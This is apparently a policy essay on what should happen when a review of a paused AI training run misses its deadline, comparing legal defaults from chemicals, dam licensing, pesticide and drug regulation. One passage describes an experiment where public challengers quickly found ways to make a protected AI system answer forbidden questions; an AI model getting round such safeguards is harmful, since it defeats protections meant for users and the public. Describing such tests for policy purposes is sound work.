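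EU chemicals law divides the burden similarly. Under Article 5 of the REACH regulation, titled "No data, no market", a company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. It may begin production three weeks after submitting the file if the agency has not objected. In that time the agency checks only that the file is complete, not the quality of the data. An AI panel would also have to study the evidence, so it would need longer, but the completeness check is worth copying because a reviewer free to call any file inadequate could keep the fixed period from ever starting.

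### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

If the pause simply persists after the deadline, the developer must not only hand over files but also persuade the panel that the run can safely continue. Critics can object that nobody knows how to prove that. A test can show that a model does something dangerous, but a clean result may mean only that the testers missed the problem.

Finke describes an experiment that illustrates this. The experimenters paid testers to try to get harmful answers from a protected system. After about 3,000 hours in total, no tester had found a way to make it answer all ten forbidden test questions, though many had made it answer some. The experimenters then opened the system to the public as a challenge, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten.

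Some researchers hope to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove, in a form a computer can check, that these algorithms meet safety requirements. According to Finke, many AI developers treat this goal as out of reach. Other researchers try to explain a model's answers by breaking its computation down into recognisable concepts, but they have not agreed on a test of success that a treaty could use. A developer that had to prove its model safe with these methods would usually fail, so a pause that ended only on such proof would in practice be a ban.

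The developer's task is easier if the panel reviewing a paused run asks a narrower question, such as whether the warning sign has a harmless explanation or whether a repair has removed it. Finke makes a similar distinction for a council of experts overseeing a treaty, which could either estimate the chance of catastrophe over, for example, the next 25 years, or judge whether researchers had solved particular technical problems. Anthropic addressed a narrow question in June 2026, when it offered the government a classifier that blocked the reported technique and did not try to show that Fable 5 was safe in every respect. The narrow question leaves out dangers that nobody has flagged, but those would not have justified a pause.

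The passage of time should not count as evidence for the developer. Finke concludes that a period without accidents under an AI treaty's limits is only weak evidence that lifting those limits would be safe. The evidence is weaker still for a half-trained model on idle chips, which has had no opportunity to cause an accident.

Finke compares ways to end a treaty and rates a fixed time limit high for ease of verification but low for accuracy, because the date arrives whether or not the danger has fallen. A condition based on progress in safety research and preparedness rates high for accuracy and medium for verification. Finke puts accuracy first for an agreement of this kind, but nobody can yet write an accurate condition. Finke therefore recommends limiting AI training for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the governments can't agree on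 the draft, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

An extension needs agreement, so after five years the burden of persuasion would shift to the governments that wanted to keep the limits. A separate clause would let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

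A half-trained model would be worthless after five years, but a review panel could follow the same order on a smaller scale. Before its first deadline, it could publish what evidence would end the pause and what would confirm it. Members can agree on this more easily before they see the results. If they can't agree even then, further tests are unlikely to settle the matter, and the 60-day extension has little value.

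### Where silence cannot give permission

Lawmakers often refuse to let silence count as approval where a mistake would harm outsiders, as the U.S. Congress did for new drugs in 1962 and new chemicals in 2016. The EU's 2006 Services Directive, which covers businesses such as hotels, builders and estate agents, instead treats a permit as granted by default if the authority does not answer in time (Article 13(4)). The period begins only when the file is complete, and the authority may extend it once if the case is complex. But a member state may choose a different rule for overriding reasons of public interest, "including a legitimate interest of third parties".

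France has gone furthest in making approval the general rule when an authority stays silent. The Sénat's committee summary *La proposition de loi visant à mettre l'administration au service des usagers* (2021) traces the older default, under which silence meant refusal, to 1864. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed that default, and two months of silence now normally means acceptance. In a written answer in the Assemblée nationale's *Rapports avec les administrés*, the government said that citizens would no longer suffer from official silence.

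From the start, France's rule that silence means acceptance had more exceptions than cases. In their Senate report, *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, Portelli and Sueur (2015) counted 1,200 state procedures in which silence meant acceptance, up from 400 before the reform, and 2,400 in which it still meant refusal. Of these exceptions, 1,800 were based on France's international commitments, national security, constitutional liberties or public order, including licences for gunsmiths and entry to highly sensitive defence sites. The other 600 were based on the nature of the decision or on "good administration", a reason that Portelli found vague. If the administration doesn't answer, a pupil's request to repeat a school year is accepted, but an application to register a boat or for refugee status is refused. By 2019, the share of procedures under the new rule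 had risen to 38% by the government's count, or 46% according to the legal scholar Armand Desprairies.

The Sénat's summary gives two reasons for caution that also apply to an AI pause. An applicant can gain a right because an office lost the file, and neighbours may not learn of a tacit decision in time to challenge it. A French developer asking an authority to lift a pause would probably fall outside the tacit acceptance rule, because its exceptions include administrative appeals and a request to withdraw an order looks much like one.

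Uncertainty about which default applies can itself be harmful. In a dispute over the "thousand cows" dairy farm, a court in Amiens held that the authority's silence meant acceptance, but the appeal court and then the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that it meant refusal. The final ruling came in September 2021. A developer could not wait that long to learn whether its run might restart, so an AI law should state the default for each deadline in its own text.

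EU environmental law rules out tacit approval for some permits. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2001) concerned Flemish and Walloon permits for activities such as waste disposal and discharges into water. In both regions, an application failed if the first authority did not answer, but the permit counted as granted if the applicant appealed and the second authority did not answer either.

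Before the case reached the Court, the Flemish government argued that it issued few permits by silence and that officials examined every application thoroughly. In court, Belgium did not dispute the breach and said only that new legislation was on its way. The Court held that the EU directives required authorities to examine each request individually, so tacit approval was incompatible with them however rarely it occurred. Belgium was slow to comply, and Agence Europe (2003) reported that the European Commission sent it another formal warning two years after the ruling. Margot Wallström, then the environment commissioner, said it was "not enough to be passive" (*Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*).

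The Belgian scheme resembles the staged default for AI, in which refusal comes first and permission later, and opponents of lapse can fairly cite the judgment against both. But those directives required a permit before anyone could begin, so the judgment matters less where a training run needs no permit. In a country that licenses large runs, the objection is much stronger if the licence also comes back into force when no decision is made, because it would cover a flagged run that nobody had cleared.

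The judgment is also a problem for supporters of escalation, because the Court relied on an earlier groundwater ruling that required an express measure, either a prohibition or an authorisation, after each investigation. A panel would fail that test if it allowed a halt to be confirmed or to end without an express decision.

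## Who gains from a missed deadline

The default is public from day 0, so everyone with an interest in a paused run can work out early how a late decision would help or hurt them.

Under a lapse rule, the developer gains if the panel runs out of time. It can send its training logs late, or so badly labelled that the reviewers need a week to sort them. It can also contest access, for example by asking a court to keep outside testers away from the half-trained model to protect trade secrets. Its home government can help from inside the panel. In the invented case, either decision needs six of nine votes, so four members can block a confirmation by voting the other way or staying away. An authority that regrets its order can also let the deadline pass without admitting that it changed its mind.

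Stalling still costs the developer something, because its chips sit idle until the deadline. Suppose a cooperative developer would get its answer on day 12. Dragging the review out to day 30 adds 18 idle days, which cost $90 million. If a confirmed halt would cost the developer $900 million in lost work and sales, and stalling always prevents one, then stalling saves money on average when the developer puts the chance of confirmation above 10%. A developer that is confident in its model does better to open its files, so those that stall will tend to be the ones that think a confirmed halt is more likely.

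If the pause continues by default after its deadline, the developer wants a quick decision and its rivals gain from delay. A competitor keeps its lead for as long as the developer's chips stay idle. It has no vote, but its government may have one, and four abstentions are enough to stop the panel from lifting the order. A cautious regulator also has a reason to delay. An official who lifts a pause too early may have to answer for a disaster, while one who asks for another test will probably face no consequences. Neither the competitor nor the regulator has to do anything, improper or otherwise, for the pause to continue.

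The same people gain more under escalation, because if the panel misses its deadline, they also get a finding of danger that they could not win six votes for.

| Default | Who gains from delay | How they can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The developer, its home state, an authority that wants to drop the case quietly | Withholding logs, contesting access, blocking or skipping the vote |
| Persistence | Rival developers and their governments, a regulator afraid of lifting too early | Doing nothing, or asking for one more test |
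| Escalation | The same, plus supporters of a halt who are short of votes | Doing nothing, or skipping the vote |

These motives are guesses in the case of training runs. American dam licensing has had a one-year deadline for decades, and court records show how people responded to it.

### One letter a year on the Klamath River

Under section 401 of the U.S. Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a project that may discharge into navigable waters must first ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality rules. The state can refuse, which blocks the licence, or attach conditions, which become part of it. If the state "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable period, at most one year, the certification requirement is waived and the federal agency can issue the licence without it. Congress wanted to stop states from delaying federal licences by failing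 to act.

A year is often too short, because the state may need a new study of fish or river flows. If the data aren't ready by the deadline, the state must either certify without them or give up its power. States and applicants got around the deadline by having the applicant withdraw its request shortly before the year ended and file it again, which everyone treated as the start of a new year.

An applicant in a hurry would never agree to such a delay, but the owner of an old dam may benefit from it. When the licence expires, FERC, the federal agency that licenses such dams, lets the owner keep operating from year to year on the old terms while the renewal is pending. Those terms are usually laxer than anything the state would now demand. The delay therefore saves the owner money, and it lets the state keep its veto.

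PacifiCorp, a power company, owned a chain of dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its 1954 licence for them expired in 2006. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and upgrading them was presumably not worth the cost. In 2010 the company signed a settlement with both states and other parties to try to retire the lower dams by 2020. The settlement obliged PacifiCorp to withdraw and refile its certification requests as often as necessary to avoid a waiver. Each year it sent a one-page letter that withdrew the request and resubmitted the same one. The plan depended on federal money, which never came.

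The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the settlement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their power over the licence. FERC called the delay regrettable but held that each letter was a new request that started a new one-year period. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, found that the letters were not new requests, that PacifiCorp's file had been complete for more than a decade, and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. Both states had therefore waived their power. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state certificate, and four of those had waited more than ten years.

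The penalty fell unevenly. California and Oregon lost the right to set conditions for PacifiCorp's licence, while PacifiCorp, which had signed the same agreement and sent the letters, lost no right of its own. The court thought that the Tribe gained at least a chance to rejoin the bargaining. (Crews took down the four lower dams in 2023 and 2024 under a later version of the settlement.)

Both sides of an AI pause could gain from putting off a decision. An authority that expects to lose the vote and a developer that fears a formal finding might agree to restart the review every month, and the developer could use its chips for something else in the meantime. The delay would hurt third parties, such as a neighbouring government that wanted a ruling on the danger.

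### Who asked for the delay?

After 2019, the legal question became who had proposed the delay. FERC found a waiver in a California case where the state had explicitly asked the applicant to withdraw and refile over five years, although their agreement to delay was unwritten. In 2021, a federal appeals court in New York upheld a waiver where the state had got an applicant to agree to a later official receipt date. Two other appeals courts refused to find a waiver where the applicant had asked for more time on its own initiative.

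The D.C. Circuit took the same view in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). Morrisville's federal licence for its hydroelectric dams was due to expire in 2015. The village asked Vermont for a certificate in January 2014, then withdrew and refiled its request in November 2014 and again in September 2015. The second time was partly because its trustees wanted new cost estimates. Vermont agreed to the second delay reluctantly and only with a firm timetable. Within a year it issued a certificate whose conditions included a minimum water level in one reservoir. Morrisville fought the conditions in the state courts and lost in 2019. It then argued that Vermont had forfeited the power to impose them by letting the village withdraw its request.

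FERC found that Morrisville had acted alone and in its own interest, and the court accepted this. The village produced internal messages discussing a suggestion from state officials that it withdraw, but the court wanted evidence that the state was trying to give itself more time. Morrisville also cited emails in which Vermont thanked it for its "cooperation", but the state had signed off that way from the beginning. The court called it gamesmanship for an applicant to gain time and later claim that the other side has lost its rights because the time ran out.

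A developer under a lapse rule could try the same thing by asking for two more weeks and then claiming that the pause had expired on the original date. A drafter can prevent that with one sentence saying that an extension at the developer's request moves the expiry date. A long dispute over who caused the delay is harder to prevent. The court did not settle that question until May 2025, almost ten years after the second withdrawal.

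Federal rules on the subject have changed with each administration, according to the Associated Press in The Independent's *EPA proposes limiting power of states and tribes to block major projects*. The first Trump administration cut back the states' power in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2023. The 2023 rule allowed automatic extensions, which the EPA proposed to repeal in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *EPA Proposes Limitations to States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power*. The EPA (2026) announced the final rule on 2 December. Under it, states and authorised tribes may no longer ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit a request, every request must contain the same listed information before the review starts, and a state can change a certificate only if the applicant agrees. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews*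 (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which means the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Lee Zeldin, who heads the EPA, accused some states of having "weaponized" the process. When the rule was still a proposal, Moneen Nasmith of the environmental law group Earthjustice said in ENR's *EPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals Limits Scope of State Clean Water* that the agency's effort "is solving a problem that doesn’t exist". The court cases don't fully support either of them. States did stall on the Klamath, but under an agreement the applicant signed, and in Vermont the applicant caused the delay. A ban on states asking applicants to withdraw would have applied to the FERC case from California. As the EPA describes it, the ban would not stop an applicant from withdrawing voluntarily.

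The House approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, and the Los Angeles Times' *House approves largest overhaul of permitting rules since clean energy era began* (2026) reported that President Trump was expected to sign it. The Senate amended the bill in November, and the published commentary on section 401 of the Clean Water Act mostly describes the earlier text. That text required a state to justify a refusal or a condition by "clear and convincing evidence", according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Over 120 Organizations Oppose Attacks on Clean Water Act in Permitting Bill* (2026). A state short of data would struggle to meet that standard, which gives an applicant a new reason to delay its studies. Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform*, which supports the bill, notes that nobody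 could sue over a state's decision to waive. If that also covers a waiver by silence, a governor who wants a pipeline could let the one-year deadline pass, and people downstream would be unable to challenge the waiver in court.

### Pesticides that outlived their approvals

A state that misses the deadline under section 401 loses its power. EU pesticide law has the opposite default: a late review leaves the product on sale. The EU approves the active substance in a pesticide for a fixed term, usually ten years the first time, and the manufacturer must apply for renewal about three years before the term ends. One national authority drafts an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority reviews it, and the Commission proposes a decision for the member states to vote on. The draft assessments often arrive years late, partly because the national authorities are short of staff.

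Article 17 of the pesticides regulation protects manufacturers from losing their market because of someone else's delay. If an approval is likely to expire before a decision "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant", the Commission must postpone the expiry for long enough to finish the examination. The manufacturer keeps selling in the meantime, so it has little to gain from a quick decision, and nothing if it expects a refusal.

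The approval of the fungicide dimoxystrobin was due to end in 2016, but the Commission repeatedly extended it until 2023, when it decided not to renew it. By then, farmers had used it for about seven years beyond the original date. The approval of another fungicide, boscalid, was due to end in 2018, and the Commission was still extending it five years later. The weedkiller glyphosate received a one-year extension in December 2022, after a public consultation drew so many comments that the food safety authority needed more time.

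Three environmental groups asked the Commission to review these extensions, and it refused. On 19 February 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled all three refusals. It held that an extension is a provisional and exceptional measure, which the Commission may not grant automatically or routinely. In each case the Commission must examine whether the applicant contributed to the delay, for instance by filing an incomplete dossier, and match the length of the extension to the work that remains.

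Since the judgments, the result of a late pesticide review depends on who made it late, roughly as it has for dams since *Hoopa Valley*. The judgments came too late to matter much for two of the three substances, because the Commission had already dropped dimoxystrobin and renewed glyphosate until 2033. In December 2025 the Commission proposed approvals without an expiry date for most active substances, which would end the dispute over extensions.

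Under a lapse rule, a developer could go ahead if the review were late, much as a company can keep selling an existing pesticide while its review is overdue. If the pause persisted instead, the developer would have to wait, like a company that can't sell a new pesticide until the review ends.

### Silence as evidence

A missed deadline can raise or lower the estimated chance that a run is dangerous, and a small shift matters most when the estimate is already close to the threshold for resuming. Suppose that 5% of paused runs are dangerous, and that reviews overrun in 60% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the safe ones because developers with something to hide delay the process. Out of 1,000 paused runs, reviews would overrun for 30 of the 50 dangerous ones and 285 of the 950 safe ones. So 30 of the 315 runs with overdue reviews, or 9.5%, would be dangerous.

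The rates might reverse if rivals delay the release of safe runs, since they have no need to delay the review of a dangerous one, which the panel would probably stop anyway. If 15 of the 50 dangerous runs and 570 of the 950 safe ones overrun, the chance that an overdue run is dangerous falls to 15 in 585, or 2.6%.

The rates are invented, and nobody has real ones, but the example shows how a fixed default can go wrong in either direction. With $3 billion of possible harm and 60 more days of review, the panel should let a run resume only if the chance of danger is below 9.1%. A pause that lapses by default would therefore wrongly release a run with a 9.5% chance of danger, and a pause that persists by default would wrongly hold a run with a 2.6% chance.

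How much a missed deadline raises the odds of danger depends on the ratio between the two overrun rates. A ratio of two to one doubles the odds, from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19. The 9.1% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 10, so dangerous runs must overrun at least 1.9 times as often as safe ones before a missed deadline alone justifies holding a run. If 32% of the safe reviews overran instead of 30%, the chance of danger would be just under 9% and the run should resume. When the stakes are high enough, the missed deadline doesn't affect the decision. For $100 billion of harm the threshold is 0.3%, so the run should stay paused whether the chance of danger is 2.6% or 9.5%, provided that more review would help.

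The default probably affects which reviews miss their deadlines. If the pause lapses without a decision, developers of dangerous runs have a reason to stall, and if it persists, rivals of safe developers do. Each default would then tend to cause missed deadlines in the cases it handles badly. The effect would be weaker if most delays came from illness, overwork or honest disagreement.

### Stopping the clock, and completing the file

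If the panel's time stops whenever it is waiting for a document, the developer can't use up that time by withholding one. If the panel asks for logs on day 5 and receives them on day 17, the deadline moves from day 30 to day 42, and those 12 days cost the developer $60 million. This removes most of the profit from stalling if the pause lapses when the deadline is missed. It does less if the pause persists, because it then delays only the date on which the developer can appeal.

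The reviewer usually decides whether a document is missing. Frances Kelsey used that power well against thalidomide, but a reviewer who simply wants more time can also use it, by asking for something new in the last week. GPA Midstream's *Final Association Comments on 2026 CWA 401 Proposal* (2026), written for pipeline and gas companies, accuses states of lengthening their reviews by "subjectively redefining completeness or receipt". The complaint is self-interested, but reviewers do have that opportunity.

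Checking the file once against a published list removes most of the discretion. An official who does not sit on the panel can do it in a day or two without assigning blame. This is the idea behind the EPA's uniform checklist. But the list may omit the document that matters. The January proposal asked for the federal application and whatever water-quality material was "readily available", which leaves out a year-long fish study. With an AI model, the important test may depend on the warning sign, in which case nobody could have listed it in advance. A drafter could allow the panel one tailored request in, say, the first five days, and stop the clock for that request only.

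### Inferences and repeat filings

Judges can also respond to missing evidence with an adverse inference, which means assuming that a document would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. American federal courts may do this with lost electronic records only if they find that the party meant to keep the information from its opponent. A developer's refusal to give access to a training run can be weighed in the same way as silence. If developers of dangerous runs refuse access twice as often as others, a refusal raises the estimated probability that the run is dangerous from 5% to 9.5%.

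Such an inference requires a finding that the document exists, and that the developer controls it and had no good reason to withhold it. The panel is the obvious body to make that finding, but if it is split on the danger, it may well split on the motive too. Some developers with safe models would also refuse, for fear of exposing their training methods. Inspectors could address that fear by reading the logs on the developer's premises and taking no copies, and a refusal would then look much worse. The inference does not address delay by a rival or a regulator, since they have no documents to withhold.

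A bar on resubmission is meant to prevent arrangements like the one on the Klamath. For AI, it would stop the authority from issuing a second provisional pause on the same warning sign, as the FRONTIER Act already does, and stop the developer from restarting a review by withdrawing its request and filing it again. Someone would then have to decide whether a filing is new. The D.C. Circuit avoided that question in 2019, because the letters were identical, and again in 2025. The question will come up quickly with training runs, because a developer can change a safety filter or retrain for a week and call the result a different model.

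States can also get around the bar by refusing "without prejudice", which lets the applicant try again. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit accepted that such a refusal counts as acting within the year. A panel could do the same on day 29 by declining to lift the pause for now. That at least produces a decision with a date and an author, which a developer can challenge.

### Making the default depend on the cause

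The most direct remedy is to make the outcome depend on who caused the delay. The pause continues if the developer made the review late and lapses if the reviewers did. Both *Hoopa Valley* and the pesticide judgments come close to this rule. The rule removes the reward for stalling on either side, and in the worked example it would keep the run with a 9.5% chance of danger paused and release the one with a 2.6% chance.

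But the courts needed years to apply it. FERC established the facts about Morrisville, and a court then reviewed them. The General Court ruled on the glyphosate extension more than two years after the Commission had granted it. A half-trained model would be obsolete after a delay that long. Many delays also have several causes. The developer may have been 12 days late with its logs while a panel member was ill for nine days, and no formula can determine which of them made the panel miss the date.

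Recording each day which side must act next takes much less judgement than deciding afterwards whether one side had a motive to delay. An AI regime could appoint a registrar, independent of the panel and the authority, to record whether the next move belongs to the developer or the reviewers. The panel's 30 days would run only on its own turns, as a chess player's clock does. Either side could dispute an entry within 24 hours, while everyone still remembers what happened, and the registrar would have another day to rule. If the registrar failed to rule, the entry would stand.

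The registrar would still have trouble with panel members who favor the developer. If the member from the developer's home state misses the vote, the lost days count against the reviewers, and letting the pause lapse then rewards the boycott. An alternate who votes in place of any absent member would solve this without an inquiry into whether the member was really ill.

A reluctant regulator gains if a pause continues past its deadline. The permitting bill before Congress included unusual penalties for agencies that miss their deadlines for an environmental review. According to Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a hostile memo on the October text, the senior career officials responsible would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the failure, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until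 it was fixed. Bookbinder doubts that the penalties are constitutional. Because they apply to any missed date, nobody needs to rule on the cause, but they would also punish officials whom a developer had kept waiting, unless the clock stopped for missing documents.

A vote of five to three with one member absent may involve no stalling. Eight people read the same file and disagreed, and an alternate in the ninth seat might have made the vote five to four. A registrar could not blame anyone for that, so a rule based on the cause of a missed deadline still needs a default for cases in which nobody is at fault.

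## What binding deadlines do to decisions

Each default depends on a guess about how reviewers will behave. Supporters of lapse expect a firm deadline to make reviewers finish their work. Supporters of persistence expect reviewers to keep working after the deadline passes, and supporters of escalation expect the threat of an unwanted halt to produce a decision on time. No panel has reviewed a paused training run, so the evidence has to come from agencies in other fields, and some of the most detailed comes from American drug approval.

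### Drug approvals just before the deadline

Before 1992, the FDA lost little by reviewing a new drug slowly. That year, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the FDA promised to finish nine in ten reviews within a fixed time. The limit was 12 months for most drugs, cut to 10 after 1997, and six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. If the FDA missed this target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff.

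Under the 1962 law, a drug stays off the market while its review is late. This resembles a pause that continues past its deadline and penalizes the reviewer for lateness. Studies of drug review deadlines can therefore show how pressure affects reviewers, but not what happens when a missed deadline counts as approval.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study of the FDA's review deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at any other time. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the rest. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal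 and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning.

FDA officials said they could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That summer Carpenter published a correction. He admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said others were missing from the FDA's own records, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

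Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few records can change the result substantially. Four or five extra warnings among 226 drugs are enough to raise a rate from 3% to 5%, and that change cut the ratio between the groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but Carpenter's 88 drugs are only 28% of his total. One possible reason is that a drug the FDA sends back gets a new deadline when its maker resubmits it, while Carpenter measured from the first submission.

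### The 2012 follow-up and the FDA's reply

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 drug approvals by the FDA between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, the sixth month had been a slow one for approvals. This is the paper's most convincing result because the surge appeared after Congress introduced the deadline.

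The safety analysis covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each drug treats, its novelty, its priority status, the year of submission and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large.

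Carpenter and his co-authors suspect that reviewers under pressure cut short the last stage of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff had complained of this in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. In a sample of drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those with deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. It is less clear whether drugs approved just before a deadline were especially unlikely to do so, because the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

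Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the data in *Time Enough for Safety* and rejected the safety finding. They say the 2012 paper contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations, and that the link is "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they correct for both. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had answered the 2008 study on the agency's behalf, so the reanalysis was not neutral. But Carpenter had already conceded some errors in the earlier data, and a result based on a couple of dozen drugs may well depend on how researchers classify a few of them. The evidence supports the claim that deadlines bunched approvals well, but the harm to safety is plausible and unproven.

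Neither paper can show whether deadlines also cause hasty refusals. The FDA can meet a deadline by either rejecting a drug or approving it, and Carpenter and his co-authors left out drugs that were never approved. A reviewer who sends an application back on the last day makes more work for the company, but puts the agency's reputation at less risk than by approving the drug.

The warning about rushed consultation carries over to an AI panel better than the numbers do. A panel with little precedent would need its last discussions more than the FDA does, since FDA reviewers can often compare a new drug with older drugs for the same disease. But the FDA's penalty would not suit a small panel. An agency with dozens of cases can promise to finish nine in ten reviews on time and still take longer over the hard ones. A panel with four cases a year would break that promise with its first late decision,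 and would feel the most pressure to decide on time in the case that most needed more time.

The panel's mistakes would also be hard to detect. At four cases a year, the panel would need about 78 years to collect as many cases as the corrected 2008 study. A mistaken halt may also leave no evidence, because nobody learns what the model would have done, whereas a bad drug approval eventually shows up in patients' records.

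### Congress's deadlines for agencies

In *Deadlines in administrative law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) used the federal government's published agenda of planned regulations to count how often Congress and the courts set deadlines and which agencies faced them. They also compared how agencies handled rules with and without deadlines. Deadlines sped up the work only modestly. Most of them applied to a few agencies and to the more important rules.

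Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. An AI panel short of time might similarly decide before the developer has answered the evidence. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the hearing before any decision, but the panel would then miss more deadlines.

The usual figures on how often agencies meet their deadlines come from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, estimated that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half. Mastrodimos (2023) repeats the number in the *Stanford Law Review*, so that article is not independent evidence for it.

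Agencies met almost 80% of court-set deadlines, a much better record than for deadlines set by Congress, according to R Street's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. Atherley blames missed deadlines on unrealistic dates and the lack of any consequence. When a court sets the date, the group that sued usually watches for delay and can go back to the judge. But judges often pick the date after hearing how long the agency needs, and agencies often agree to a date in a settlement, so some of the difference may come from easier deadlines rather than a stronger threat.

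*Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2012, treats lateness partly as a choice. In its account, managers consider a rule's political risk and their available staff, and delay some rules to make room for others. An AI panel that reviewed only training runs would have no other work to put first. If it also handled chip exports and cyberattacks, a little-noticed pause on one developer's run could wait a long time for a decision.

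This evidence counts against a deadline that has no consequence if the panel misses it. It doesn't show which consequence works best, though the EPA's record on hazardous waste suggests that a strict default can work.

### What a court does with a late agency

A developer whose pause has outlasted its deadline might sue, but Gersen and O'Connell explain that essentially the only remedy in American courts is an order for the agency to act by a new date. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* adds that a person harmed by delay can sue only over a discrete action the agency is legally required to take. Whether Congress sets a fixed date or requires action within a "reasonable time" greatly affects how courts review the delay.

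Courts disagree about whether a judge must order an agency to act after it misses a fixed deadline set by Congress (Sylvester 2024). The federal appeals court in Denver has held that the judge must, while the one in Washington may decline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Washington court found that the FDA was breaking its 180-day limit for reviewing generic drugs but refused to grant one company an order, because this would only have moved that company ahead of others in the queue. An AI panel with few cases would have no such queue, so a court would find it harder to excuse the delay on that ground.

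An agency that misses a deadline usually keeps its power to decide. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Secretary had missed a 120-day limit for ruling on whether a county had misspent federal training money. The Supreme Court held that he could still recover the money because Congress had not specified a consequence for missing the deadline. If an AI law set a 30-day review deadline without a default outcome, a court would probably let the panel confirm the pause on day 50. The case does not settle whether the run must stay stopped between day 30 and day 50, so a default needs to specify this.

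### When silence counts as approval

A fair test of deemed approval would compare similar applications to the same authority, some with automatic approval and some without, and measure how quickly the authority decides, how often it refuses and how many mistakes it makes. The evidence from drug trials includes some measurements but does not meet this standard.

In 2018 China's drug regulator adopted tacit approval for clinical trials, which lets a company start its trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days of accepting the application. *The Economist* reported in 2025 that the wait for approval of a first trial in humans had fallen from 501 days to 87. Over much the same period, the regulator also roughly quadrupled its staff and cleared a backlog of about 20,000 applications, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the drop came from the new default and how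 much from the extra staff. The figures also don't measure how many dangerous trials began because nobody objected in time.

The FDA has a similar rule for drug trials, which can go ahead after 30 days unless the agency objects. Two FDA officials, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, found that the agency put about 9% of roughly 1,400 new trial applications on hold in 2013, so reviewers can evidently object in time. But there is no comparable group of applications without the 30-day rule, so it is unclear whether the rule raised or lowered that share.

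A reviewer may refuse an application just to prevent its automatic approval, as American states can under the Clean Water Act. For an AI pause that lapses without a decision, the equivalent would be a hurried vote to confirm it on day 29. A panel that needs six votes to confirm would find this harder than a single official would, so a divided panel is more likely to let the pause lapse than to confirm it in haste.

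Applicants don't always use an automatic approval. Under American securities law, a company's registration to sell shares takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company postpones it. Almost every company going public postpones it because it would rather wait for the regulator's review. An AI developer might also wait if its customers or insurers would not accept a model with an unresolved warning, but it has less reason to when idle chips cost it $5 million a day.

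These results are only weak evidence about paused AI runs. They suggest that automatic approval can shorten waiting times when most applications are routine and the authority has enough staff. An AI panel would see only runs that had already triggered an alarm, and it might be unable to resolve the hardest ones no matter how many staff it had.

### A research pause that outlasted its deadline

The U.S. government has paused risky research while it prepared a decision, and then missed its own deadline. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a virus or another biological agent more harmful or more contagious. The order required agencies to suspend federally funded research of this kind within the United States. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days, until 2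 September 2025, to replace the existing research policy.

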